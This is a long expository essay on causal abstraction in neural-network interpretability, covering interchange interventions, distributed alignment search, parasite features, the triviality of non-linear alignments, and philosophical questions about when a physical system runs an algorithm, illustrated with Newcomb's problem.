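- H1 = X1 − X2 if this is positive, and 0 otherwise
- H2 = X2 − X1 if this is positive, and 0 otherwise
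- H3 = X3 − X4 if this is positive, and 0 otherwise
- H4 = X4 − X3 if this is positive, and 0 otherwise

Let D1 = H1 + H2 and D2 = H3 + H4. These are the sizes of the differences within each pair. After another layer of neurons, which the circuit ignores, the output is

Y = |D1 − D2| − 0.99 × (D1 + D2)

or 0 if this is negative. An output of 0 counts as C = 1, and a positive output counts as C = 0.

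The 0.99 terms have to be negative. On the input (0, 1, 0, 1), both pairs differ, so C should be 1. The formula gives −1.98, so Y is 0, as required. Adding the terms would make Y 1.98, which is wrong. The formula for a larger version of this network, in Geiger and colleagues' longer paper, also subtracts them. The weight is slightly less than 1 because |D1 − D2| never exceeds D1 + D2, so a weight of exactly 1 would always make the output 0.

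The cell for B1 is {H1, H2} and the cell for B2 is {H3, H4}. In each cell, equal values mean that the pair matches. The following table patches values from the input (1, 0, 1, 1) into a run on (0, 0, 0, 1):

| Run | H1, H2, H3, H4 | B1 | B2 | C in the circuit | Y in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base input, no patch | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| source input, no patch | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
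| base input, B1's cell patched | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| base input, B2's cell patched | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both unpatched runs give C = 0, and both patches correctly change it to 1. With inputs of 0 and 1, D1 and D2 can each only be 0 or 1, and the network gives the right answer for all four combinations. Every patch of these cells therefore succeeds, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

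A perfect score can miss hard interventions that have different effects in the two models. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a perfect score as a sign that all possible interventions have the same effect in both, which is too strong if that includes every hard intervention. Suppose we set H1 and H2 both to 1 while the second pair matches. The two values are equal, so B1 and B2 are both 1 and the circuit has C = 1. But D1 is now 2, and Y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which counts as C = 0. No input makes H1 and H2 both positive, so no patch of the whole cell can reveal the disagreement. Geiger and colleagues accept this limit and require constructive abstraction to hold only for interventions that use values the network reaches on some input.

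### Learning where to patch

We know where to patch the matching-pairs network because its designers chose the weights by hand. To find where to patch a trained network, researchers used to try one group of neurons after another. This search is slow and can miss a variable spread across neurons that also store other variables.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees, much like the one in the earlier example of a translation:

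- H1 = X1 cos 20° − X2 sin 20°
- H2 = X1 sin 20° + X2 cos 20°

The network returns "true" if H1 + H2 is greater than 1.8, which happens only if both inputs are 1. If H1 stored the first input, then with (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source, patching H1 would change the stored value from 0 to 1, and the network would return "true". But the sum is 0.60 from the source plus 0.94 from the base, or 1.54, so the network returns "false". If we first rotate the hidden values back by 20 degrees, patch the first coordinate and then restore the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the network returns "true".

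*Distributed alignment search* finds such a rotation automatically. Researchers choose a layer, an algorithm, and how many coordinates to use for each of the algorithm's variables. The search starts with a rotation, patches the chosen coordinates for many pairs of inputs, and compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's. It then adjusts the rotation in small steps to reduce the errors, keeping the network's weights fixed. Researchers then test the resulting rotation on new pairs of inputs.

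Geiger and colleagues trained a network on a version of the matching-pairs task with more varied inputs, and the search found an alignment with 100% interchange intervention accuracy. The search also found an alignment with 100% accuracy for a language model that classified whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in only one word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The algorithm's variable represented whether the differing word in the first sentence entails the one in the second.

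The two perfect scores meant different things. In the language model, the patched values could be split further into one part for each word. The location stored the two words, from which later layers could compute the relation, and patching both words together had the same effect as patching the relation. In the matching-pairs network, the values for "the first pair matches" could not be split into values for the two items. So a perfect score shows that a location can play the variable's role in the tested patches, even if the network has not yet computed the variable's value there.

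### From sentence pairs to calendar arithmetic

Early experiments showed that the method could distinguish between networks and between algorithms. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues tested networks on sentence pairs such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", which contradict each other. A network based on BERT, a pretrained language model, classified 88% of difficult test pairs correctly, compared with 46% for an older type of network trained from scratch. Patches showed that the BERT network partly followed the tree-shaped logic that had generated the correct answers, while the weaker network showed no such structure.

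In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights. They asked it to say yes only if a price lay between two given amounts, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. Their version of distributed alignment search also learned how many coordinates each variable needed. They compared four algorithms. Two checked whether the price was above the lower limit, and one of these also had a variable for the upper limit. Both reached at least 85% accuracy. The other two, one using the midpoint of the range and one storing the whole range as a single variable, peaked at about 72%. A random rotation already scored about 60% for these two, so 72% is weaker evidence than it seems.

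Intermediate scores are generally hard to interpret. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether an algorithm with 70% accuracy is mostly right or completely misleading. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They could patch each number separately in the first four layers, but only the total remained by layer 11. In between, the algorithm that adds the first two numbers first scored higher than the two that start with another pair, but none was fully accurate.

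The network may be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs, so that one algorithm fits some inputs and another fits the rest. One method divides the inputs among several algorithms and assigns any remaining inputs to a trivial one that doesn't specify intermediate steps. On a task with 64 logical expressions, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs with perfect accuracy, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%.

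The method selects inputs because patches between them succeed, so perfect accuracy on those inputs is expected. The coverage is more informative, and it would be more convincing if a simple rule predicted which inputs belong to which algorithm. At an accuracy threshold of 80%, the single algorithms also covered all the inputs, so combining them brought no improvement.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found one intermediate variable that served several tasks. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, rather than counting around the circle in which it represents the months.

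The search located this step at layer 18. Patches applied just before a calculation in that layer could change the starting month or the number of months to add with over 95% accuracy. Just after the calculation, accuracy for the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points, and patches could change the answer instead. The pattern was similar for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

Feucht and colleagues then patched values between tasks. Patching values from "6+8=" into any question about months should make Llama answer February. These patches worked at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and for months they worked about as often as Llama answered ordinary questions correctly. In the other direction, patches from month questions into addition problems produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of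 14. They never produced the name of a month. The patches also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September.

Even when Llama gave the wrong month, the patch often produced the correct sum. For questions such as "what is twenty months after October?", where the sum is 30, it did so in 63% of interventions. In these cases, the addition was right and the error came from converting the sum to a month. Each search used only one task, so the training did not reward transfer between tasks. This makes the result harder to explain as an accident of the search than a high score on a single task would be.

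### States that no input produces

Patches can put a network into a state it never reaches by itself, even when every copied number comes from a real run. In the matching-pairs network, the input (0, 1, 0, 0) gives H1 = 0 and H2 = 1, and the input (1, 0, 0, 0) gives H1 = 1 and H2 = 0. If we copy only H1 from the second run into the first, both become 1, the state where the network and the circuit disagree.

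Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this is a general problem. Suppose the natural states of two neurons lie in a disc of radius r around zero. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge. Taking the first number from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc. Some possible patches will produce states outside the natural region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In tests of three common methods, including distributed alignment search on Alpaca, patched states differed measurably from natural ones.

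Such states are often harmless. If the later layers ignore some direction of change, moving along it can't affect the output. But an unnatural state can also activate a part of the network that natural states leave switched off. Grant and colleagues give an example in which four numbers, h1 to h4, feed three neurons:

- U1 = 0.75 h1 + 0.25 h2 + 0.5 h4 − 0.5
- U2 = h2 − 0.5
- U3 = h1 + h2 − h3 − h4

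Negative results again become 0, and the network returns class A if any of the three neurons is positive. The natural states for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates U1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates U2. The natural states for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate none of the three neurons.

A common type of patch adds the average difference between the classes to a state. To turn B into A here, that difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network then returns A, but only because U3 is 0.5. No natural state activates U3, so this result is little evidence of how the network normally recognises class A. In an extended version of the example, the same patch works in some contexts but produces a third class in others, where no natural state would produce that class.

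To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues added a penalty that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the same high-level values. On Alpaca, a small penalty brought patched states closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In an artificial classification task, rotations learned with the penalty alone worked better on classes outside the training set. Grant and colleagues caution that closer states can still activate hidden parts of a network.

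### Parasite features

A patch can also succeed by connecting two normally unrelated parts of a network. An alignment search that allows arbitrary one-to-one maps can match any network to any algorithm, so researchers usually restrict it to rotations or other linear maps. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this restriction is not enough.

They imagine a language model with an extra neuron, g, that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine but affects nothing else. Suppose g is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and that another coordinate, n, makes the verb plural if n is positive and singular otherwise. Both subjects are singular, so let n = −0.5 for each.

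A search that can rotate the two coordinates might select the diagonal (g + n)/√2 to patch. Patching it from "the woman" into "the man" raises both g and n by 1, which brings n to 0.5 and makes the verb plural. The subject's gender then seems to determine whether the verb is plural, though g has no effect on the verb in the network. Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a *parasite feature*. It needs one direction that separates the inputs and another that changes the output, even if the network never uses the first to control the second.

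They proved that a linear map can create a parasite feature whenever the inputs are separated clearly enough, and that a rotation can do so under stricter conditions. They then found one for gender and verb number in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, using a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

The second experiment is more worrying than the first because its hypothesis is plausible, whereas nobody would propose that English verbs agree with gender. If Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64 with the schoolbook algorithm, it carries a 1 because the units digits add up to 11. Replacing that carry with the one from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The two-coordinate map found patches that did this well, but rotations alone could not.

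Sutter and colleagues then deleted the two coordinates. Llama's accuracy on two-digit sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of coordinates left it at 99.12% ± 0.13 on average. If addition depended on the supposed carry, deleting it should have caused many errors, so the result makes the proposed explanation unlikely. It doesn't prove that Llama makes no use of these coordinates, because the drop is slightly outside the range for random pairs and language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The same method could also make the supposed carry shift answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would not do.

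A map of the patched coordinates gives further evidence. For a real feature, such as the subject's grammatical number, natural inputs already lie in the regions that produce the corresponding outputs. For the parasite features, the inputs formed two separate groups in a region where moving them did not change the output, and the direction that did change it was perpendicular to the one separating the groups.

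The penalty for unnatural states may not detect such cases, because a parasite feature can move the network into a state that it reaches naturally on other inputs, such as a sentence with a plural subject. Deleting the coordinates, or trying the patch on a task that the search never used, tests something that interchange intervention accuracy does not measure.

### One variable for several places or networks

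A high-level variable often corresponds to several places in a network. Pîslar and colleagues could patch each number in their experiment at any of the first four layers. In Llama, the number of months to add reaches the last word position at layer 15 and takes part in the addition at layer 18. These are copies in a chain, where each one helps determine the next. Patching an early copy changes the later ones, but patching the last copy leaves the earlier ones unchanged. The earlier copies then don't affect the output if their influence passes entirely through the last one. So we can treat the chain as one variable and read its value from the last copy, as long as the high-level model includes only the output and not the earlier layers.

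Copies in the same layer are more like P and A in Newcomb's problem. Suppose two neurons in a layer always hold the same value, and the network returns "yes" if either is 1. If both are 1 and we patch only one to 0, the answer stays "yes", so we have to patch both to change it. A single high-level variable can represent the two neurons if we always patch them together, but then we never test what happens when they differ.

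The same applies when the predictor and the agent run identical copies of a network on the same input. Copying values from the predictor's run into the agent's run changes nothing, because the values are already the same. If we take values from a run on a different input, we can patch them into both runs or only one. As with Lorenz and Tull's interchange abstraction, putting P and A in one cell allows only joint interventions, so F gets a perfect score. To test whether F can replace two separate variables, we also have to patch one run alone.

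Separately trained networks may represent the same quantity with different patterns, so in *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) learns a separate rotation for each network and then patches the rotated values from one network into the other, in both directions. The score is the lower of the two accuracies.

Grant's networks read a sequence of symbols, count up to 20 of them, and then produce the same number of responses. Patches worked well between gated recurrent units that had the same design but different random starting weights. These networks carry a running state from one symbol to the next. Patches between their hidden states and those of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, had low accuracy. Earlier research had found that the transformers recompute the count from the whole sequence at each step, so their hidden states contain no running count to replace.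 The two types of network still scored as fairly similar on two common measures that don't use interventions.

Patches also transferred less well between networks trained on different tasks. Some networks had to give the count's remainder after division by 4, and others had to round the count to the nearest multiple of 3. Distributed alignment search found a count variable in both kinds of network, but the patterns for the count differed between tasks. In another experiment, Grant trained copies of a 1.5-billion-weight language model to produce either toxic or harmless text. Patches between two toxic copies were more accurate than patches between a toxic copy and a harmless one.

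Easy transfer between networks doesn't always mean they are similar. *Model stitching*, an older method, learns a map that replaces the second network's entire state with values computed from the first. In Grant's counting task, stitching was almost perfectly accurate with a map that kept only two dimensions, whereas Model Alignment Search needed about four. Stitching is easier because it can draw on information that the first network stores but never uses, and because it needs only one workable state for each answer.

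Transfer between networks is also different from sharing a causal variable. Patching an activation from one counting network into another sets the count only in the second, so it is a single-run intervention. To treat the two counts as one variable, we would feed both networks the same sequence and set both counts together. This requires a way to read and set the count in each network, but the activation patterns that represent the count don't have to be interchangeable between networks.

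## Which physical systems count as running the algorithm

To set the output of f "wherever it runs", an engineer first has to find the systems that run it. This is easy with two ordinary computers, because somebody installed the program on both, but harder with a brain, a trained neural network, or a predictor whose design is secret. Under one test, a system runs f if there is a map from the system's states to the algorithm's states, but philosophers noticed decades ago that such maps are very easy to find.

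### Rocks and walls

Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) gave the best-known arguments that the test is trivial. Suppose an algorithm goes through the states "read", "write", "read", "write". A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so call its states over four seconds r1, r2, r3 and r4. If "read" means "r1 or r3" and "write" means "r2 or r4", the rock goes through the algorithm's states in the right order. The same method works for any algorithm and nearly any object. Searle thought the wall behind him contained some pattern of moving molecules that matched a word processor. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives another example, the changing shape of a falling leaf's shadow.

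The usual reply is that an algorithm also determines what would have happened on other inputs. A videotape of someone's life shows the same events in the same order, but it would not respond if one of them were different. Putnam argued that even this requirement is too weak, because we can define the states however we like. For example, we could tape a two-position dial to the rock and let the positions stand for the thermostat's inputs, "cold" and "warm". We could then define the output "on" as any state of the rock with the dial at the first position, and "off" as any state with it at the second. The rock would give the right output for both inputs, although it computes nothing.

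In 1996, David Chalmers answered that an algorithm's state has several components, each of which must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and that these parts must affect one another as the components do. To run the matching-pairs circuit, a rock would need one part for B1 and another for B2, and changing only the first part would have to change the output. *Physical Computing* (2022) describes causal accounts like this one and counterfactual accounts, and notes that both require relations between physical states to follow the relations in the computation.

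### Abstraction under translation

Chalmers's proposal leaves open what counts as a part and when two causal structures match. Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to fill in these details in their paper on computational explanation. Let L be a causal model of the system and H a causal model of the computation. They propose that L implements H if H is a constructive abstraction of some translation of L drawn from a suitable class. They allow translation because they could not find the variables of the matching-pairs circuit in a trained network without first rotating the values in a layer.

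An early version of the paper offered this only as a necessary condition, under the slogan "No Computation without Abstraction". The later version uses it as a definition but keeps the early version's two reasons for caution. First, some philosophers think that a system computes only if its internal states represent something, and causal structure alone may not guarantee this. Second, the interventions that a translation requires may be so complicated or unnatural that we would hesitate to say the system runs the algorithm.

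The paper's example shows the second problem. A circuit has four inputs, A1 to A4, and two intermediate variables, D1 and D2. D1 records whether A1 and A2 match. D2 computes the final answer directly from the four inputs, and the output C copies D2, so D1 has no effect on the output.

We can translate the circuit by letting B1 equal D1 and letting B2 be 1 if D1 and D2 are equal and 0 otherwise. B2 is then 1 exactly when A3 and A4 match, and C is 1 exactly when B1 and B2 are equal. This is the matching-pairs circuit, so by the definition the original circuit implements it. On the inputs 0, 1, 0, 0, the output is 0, and setting D1 to 1 leaves it at 0. To set B1 to 1, an engineer has to hold D1 at 1 and also rewire D2 so that it is 1 exactly when A3 and A4 match. The output then becomes 1, as the algorithm requires, but mostly because of the rewiring. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that many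 people would deny that this circuit compares the two pairs separately.

### Every algorithm in every network

How much a translation can do became clear when Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a triviality theorem for neural networks. It has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for texts and for digital images.
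2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different states.
3. From every layer, the network can still reach every possible output if someone puts that layer into the right state.
4. The network is large enough. It must have a separate neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in an order that fits the algorithm, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
5. The network gives the same output as the algorithm on every input.

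Under these assumptions, the algorithm is an abstraction of some translation of the network. The translation works one layer at a time and leaves the inputs and outputs unchanged. The abstraction holds for interchange interventions, including those that copy values from patched runs.

The proof works by constructing the translation. For example, the matching-pairs circuit has 16 possible inputs, and a network might give the right answers by a method other than the circuit's. We number the inputs from 1 to 16 and translate one layer of the network so that each new coordinate contains the number of the current input. With two coordinates, the states that occur without interventions are (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on up to (16, 16). We assign the first coordinate to B1. Since it identifies the whole input, we can read the correct value of B1 from it, and the second coordinate provides everything else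 we need.

If we patch B1 from input 3 into a run on input 8, the layer is in the state (3, 8), which no input produces. We have not yet decided which state of the original network this pair stands for, so we work out what the algorithm would return with B1 from input 3 and the rest from input 8, and choose an unused network state that leads to that output. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. We do the same for all 240 mixed pairs, and every patch succeeds.

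The full proof covers infinitely many inputs and several layers. It requires a different real number for each state that can occur and enough unused states for the mixed cases. Both are possible because there are uncountably many real numbers. A physical computer stores only finitely many digits, so the theorem describes an idealised network.

The patched network gives the algorithm's answers because we put those answers into the translation. Anyone building the translation would have to run the algorithm first. We therefore learn very little from the patches about how the network computes its output.

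Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such translations could be learned from examples. They tried selecting neurons without translating them, applying linear maps such as rotations, and applying flexible non-linear maps (reversible neural networks). In a small network trained on the matching-pairs task, linear maps found the algorithm's variables in the early layers, but accuracy dropped sharply in the third layer. With non-linear maps the drop disappeared, so the variables no longer seemed to have a particular location. On an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map still reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy.

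The second task used the Pythia language models. After a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the correct continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. Only the two largest of the four model sizes learned the task, but the non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with all four. They also scored 100% on models with random weights.

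These untrained models cannot do the task at all, which violates the fifth assumption, so the result goes beyond the theorem. If a network cannot identify who received the mango but the patched network can, the map must supply most of that ability.

Some algorithms were harder to fit. One hypothesis was that the matching-pairs network copies the first item into an internal variable and does the rest in one step. All three kinds of map scored around 50% for this algorithm, and Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear maps. Geiger and colleagues stress such failures and describe the required interventions as strikingly difficult to find. That description fits the copying algorithm but not the task with the names.

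### Merging unrelated systems

The theorem keeps the inputs and outputs fixed and requires the network to give the right answers, so it does not imply that rocks are computers. But it makes "runs the same algorithm" mean little more than "computes the same function and is big enough". A network that adds numbers by any method would count as running both the schoolbook method and the method of counting up. If we may also translate inputs and outputs, the network doesn't even need to give correct answers. For example, a machine that always returns the opposite of f's answer runs f under a translation that swaps "one box" and "two boxes".

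In Newcomb's problem, the effect of setting F depends on which systems count as running f. Suppose a lamp receives the same input as the two computers and is lit exactly when f returns "one box". A neighbour pays the agent $500 if the lamp is lit. Under a loose enough definition of implementation, the lamp counts as a third run of f. If f(x) is "one box", the payoff without interventions is $1,000,500. Setting F to "two boxes" reduces it by $999,000 if only the two computers count as runs, and by $999,500 if the lamp counts too, because the intervention then also turns off the lamp.

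The conditions for merging P and A do not determine which figure is right, because f does not appear in them and the lamp matches the machines in every context. To exclude the lamp, we need a stricter account of implementation than one that requires only that some translation exists.

### Restricting the translations

The most common restriction in research on neural networks is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Some evidence supports this restriction. Researchers have found linear variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and many other tasks, and a later layer can easily use information that a linear map can extract. The largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested began to learn the task with the names after about 3,000 training steps. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's performance, while the most complex non-linear maps were nearly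 perfect throughout training, even before the model had learned anything.

Yet running an algorithm does not require linear storage. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store each symbol in a sequence as the direction of a pattern and the symbol's position as the pattern's size. They know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, but researchers who look only for linear variables are unlikely to find a non-linear one. Linear maps can also be too permissive, as the parasite features for gender and verb number showed.

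Whether a translation is linear also depends on how we represent the states. In the circuit with the idle variable D1, the translation sets B2 to 1 if D1 and D2 are equal. This function is not linear in ordinary arithmetic, but in single-bit arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0, it is D1 + D2 + 1, which is linear apart from the constant. A rule that allowed only linear maps would therefore allow or forbid this translation depending on which arithmetic we used.

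A second option is to prefer simple translations, whether linear or not. We could then reject the map in the proof because it needs a separate entry for each of 240 mixed pairs. The experiments suggest that simplicity reflects a real property of the model. As the largest Pythia model was trained, simpler and simpler maps became sufficient, until a single-layer non-linear map achieved perfect alignment.

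But there is no obvious point at which a map becomes too complex. Sutter and colleagues compare the problem with an older debate about *probes*, small models trained to read information from a network's internal states. A powerful probe can learn the task itself instead of finding an answer that the network has already computed. Researchers proposed limiting how much a probe can memorise, reporting its complexity along with its accuracy, or measuring the length of the shortest combined description of the probe and its errors. None of these became the accepted solution. Preferring simpler maps would not settle the case of the idle variable either, since its translation needs only one comparison.

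We could instead test whether the map still works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on texts with one set of names and tested it on texts with another, its accuracy was low. A map that had found how the model tracks names in general should have done better. But their maps did generalise to new texts with familiar names, even in untrained models, so the result of this test depends on how different the new inputs are.

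Geiger and colleagues favour this approach, but as a test of good explanations, not of implementation. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces. If the child is using the matching-pairs algorithm and can tell up from down, they should be able to do the same with pairs of arrows. Geiger and colleagues also report that variables found with linear maps have helped researchers predict how language models will handle variants of a task, such as a price in a different currency. A translation built from a list of known cases gives no such predictions.

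The requirement would have odd results as a definition of implementation. A machine that can add only two-digit numbers may still use the schoolbook method. Whether a machine is running f at noon should also not depend on which further inputs interest the person studying it. Geiger and colleagues avoid these results by keeping a minimal notion of implementation that allows any translation. They concede that many true claims of implementation explain very little, but argue that even a contrived translation gives complete control over the system, because each high-level variable can be set without disturbing the others. This is reasonable for someone who wants to control one network, but it does not help decide whether the lamp belongs with the two computers, because the lamp also implements the algorithm under the minimal notion.

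Finally, the system's internal states must represent the right things. Geiger and colleagues list three requirements for a state to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in the task, and the state can misrepresent the property. The idle variable D1 fails the second requirement because it carries information about the first pair that the circuit never uses.

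We usually decide what an internal state represents by looking at its causes and effects within the computation. It would therefore be circular to use what the state represents to determine which computation the system is running. An independent theory of what states represent would avoid this circularity, but philosophers do not agree on one.

The third requirement, that the state can misrepresent the property, raises a further difficulty. Suppose a network treats one particular pair of different items as matching and therefore gives a wrong answer. We can describe it as running the matching-pairs algorithm with a mistake, or as running without error an algorithm that includes this exception. The second description fits the network perfectly, so to call the answer a mistake we have to prefer the simpler algorithm despite its worse fit. The same choice arises for a predictor's machine that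 returns the wrong answer 1% of the time, which we can describe as running f unreliably or as reliably running something slightly different from f.

### An abstraction that credits the wrong input

A valid abstraction can misdescribe a computation even without an elaborate translation. The forum post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives an example with five variables. X1 and X2 are inputs, X3 copies X1, X4 copies X2, and the output X5 copies X3, so X1 alone determines the output. The only inputs that occur are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

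The proposed abstraction is a chain in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. Y1 stands for X2, Y2 for X3 and Y3 for X5. The two models agree whenever the inputs are equal, and they also agree if someone sets the middle variable. For example, with inputs (0, 0) and X3 held at 1, X5 becomes 1, and the chain gives Y1 = 0, Y2 = 1 and Y3 = 1. The chain therefore passes the test, although it presents X2 as the cause of the output. On the input (1, 0), it would predict an output of 0, but the real output is 1.

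One commenter replied that the abstraction should explicitly state the condition that X1 equals X2. The post's author agreed that this would make the predictions correct, but not the explanation, since X2 does nothing even when the inputs are equal. Another commenter pointed out that every causal model depends on assumptions about its inputs. For any abstraction that holds on some set of inputs, one can invent a low-level model that behaves the same on that set and differently on a new input. This is true, but no invented model is needed here because the existing equations already show which input matters.

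The puzzle depends on excluding inputs that differ. If someone could set X2 alone, the output would stay the same and the chain would fail. P and A are in the same position if we allow only joint interventions. A model in which the agent's own output fills the opaque box would then also pass the test.

### Same code, same algorithm or same function

Suppose we had a satisfactory restriction on translations. We would still have to decide how alike two systems must be before we treat them as runs of one thing. For a calculator that adds 6288 and 1048 by the schoolbook method, there are at least four standards:

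| Second machine | Same code | Same algorithm | Same function | Same answer here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact copy of the program | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| same steps in another programming language | no | yes | yes | yes |
| counts up from 6288 | no | no | yes | yes |
| always returns 7336 | no | no | no | yes |

Requiring identical code is the easiest test to check, but it is too strict for most purposes. Renaming a variable changes the code but not what the program does. A predictor that rewrote the agent's program to run on a faster machine would be running different code, even if it followed every step of the original.

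Whether two systems run the same algorithm depends on the level of detail at which we describe them. Geiger and colleagues give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a general method for training neural networks. Adam is a version of it with a particular rule for adjusting the size of each step, and a Python program for Adam must also specify details such as the initial learning rate. Two Adam programs with different initial learning rates run the same algorithm if we describe them only as Adam, but different algorithms if the description includes the rate. To apply causal abstraction, we have to name a high-level model and ask whether both systems implement it. If that model contains only the inputs and the output, the schoolbook calculator and the one that counts up both implement it, and any two systems that compute the same function count as running the same algorithm.

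To tell whether two machines compute the same function, we may need to know what their symbols mean. The philosopher Mark Sprevak gives the example of two programs that add, one using Arabic numerals and the other Roman numerals. We couldn't tell that both compute sums by comparing the strings "12" and "XII" unless we knew how to read them. The two machines must also agree on every possible input, including those neither will ever receive, and no general procedure can decide this for every pair of programs.

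Under the weakest standard, a system counts if it gives the same answer on the present input, so the machine that always returns 7336 counts. That machine would return 7336 for any other sum too, so it is hard to see why changing "the output of the addition program" should change its display. But if the input is fixed, the machine's output agrees with the calculator's in every context, and the conditions for merging are satisfied.

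### Replacing every instance of a program

A discussion on the forum LessWrong shows what can go wrong if the standard is too loose. The user reavowed had asked whether one could evaluate a choice by replacing the agent's program with a constant wherever it occurs in a larger program. Another commenter answered that the hard part is defining "all instances" when the program can appear in modified but logically equivalent forms, and suggested a definition. Under this definition, for any two programs A and B, setting A's output to 1 makes B return 2 if some program C is provably equivalent to B and returns 2 once we replace every exact copy of A in C with 1.

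reavowed objected that this is "overly permissive" and gave a general construction. Suppose A in fact returns a. Let B′ be B with each copy of A replaced by some differently written program that also returns a. For any number k, define

C = B′ + k × (A − a)

Since A − a is 0, C returns the same value as B, which we can prove by running the programs. But the only exact copy of A in C is in the added term. If we replace that copy with 1, C returns B′ + k × (1 − a). As long as a is not 1, we can get any result by choosing k.

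In Newcomb's problem, write "one box" as 0 and "two boxes" as 1, and let B compute the payoff:

B = 1,000,000 × (1 − f(x)) + 1,000 × f(x)

In B, the first f(x) is the predictor's run and the second is the agent's. If f(x) is 0, B returns 1,000,000. Setting both runs to 1 should give 1,000. But C = B′ + k × f(x) is also equivalent to B, and replacing f(x) with 1 in C gives 1,000,000 + k. The agent would then get $5 for taking both boxes if k = −999,995, and $2,000,000 if k = 1,000,000.

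The other commenter presented the definition as equivalent to "A = 1 provably implies B = 2", which has the same defect. If we can prove that A is not 1, then "A = 1" implies every statement, because anything follows from a contradiction.

In reavowed's proposed repair, we search B as written for subprograms that are provably equivalent to A, replace only those with 1, and run the result. If B contains no such subprograms, it stays unchanged. Nobody can add a term with an arbitrary k. In the payoff program, this repair changes both occurrences of f(x) and gives the correct $1,000.

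The repair must also compare f with other subprograms on all inputs, not only on x. If A is a program with its input already filled in, such as f(x), then every subprogram that returns the same number is provably equivalent to it. Suppose the payoff program also subtracts a bank fee, and a separate routine calculates that the fee is $0. This routine returns 0, just as f(x) does, so without this restriction the repair would replace it with 1 and reduce the payoff to $999.

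The other commenter was not satisfied, and asked what counts as a subprogram if the world is a grid in Conway's Game of Life, where each cell switches on or off according to the state of its neighbours and large patterns of cells can work as computers. The rules are stated only in terms of cells, so a definition of "subprogram" in those terms might fail to cover the programs that those computers run. reavowed agreed that the problem was deep and did not claim to have solved it, but replied that functional decision theory has the same problem, since its agents would have to recognise their own decision function inside such a grid. Finding f there requires a map from patterns of cells to the program's variables, so the repair still depends on restricting which maps are allowed.

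## Changing a machine's output and changing a function's value

Even if we knew which machines run f, "if f had returned something else" could mean several things. Suppose f(x) is "one box", so both machines return "one box" and the payoff is $1,000,000. The phrase could then mean that one machine malfunctions, that someone installs a different program on both machines, or that the function itself has another value at x.

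| Supposition | Runs that return "two boxes" | Value of f at x | Payoff | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the agent's machine malfunctions | the agent's | one box | $1,001,000 | yes |
| the predictor's machine malfunctions | the predictor's | one box | $0 | yes |
| both machines get a new program | both | one box | $1,000 | yes |
| f has another value at x | those that still compute f | two boxes | $1,000 if both still compute f | no |

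A malfunction has the same effect as an intervention on a single run. Installing a new program on both machines changes the table variable T, but it does not change f, which the machines no longer compute. The function f cannot have the value "two boxes" at x, because any function with that value at x is a different function. Philosophers call a conditional that supposes something impossible a *counterpossible*.

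The last two rows have the same payoff, but they can affect different machines. If an update makes every schoolbook calculator return 7337 for 6288 + 1048, a calculator that counts up still shows 7336. If the sum itself were 7337, every calculator that added correctly would show 7337, whatever its method.

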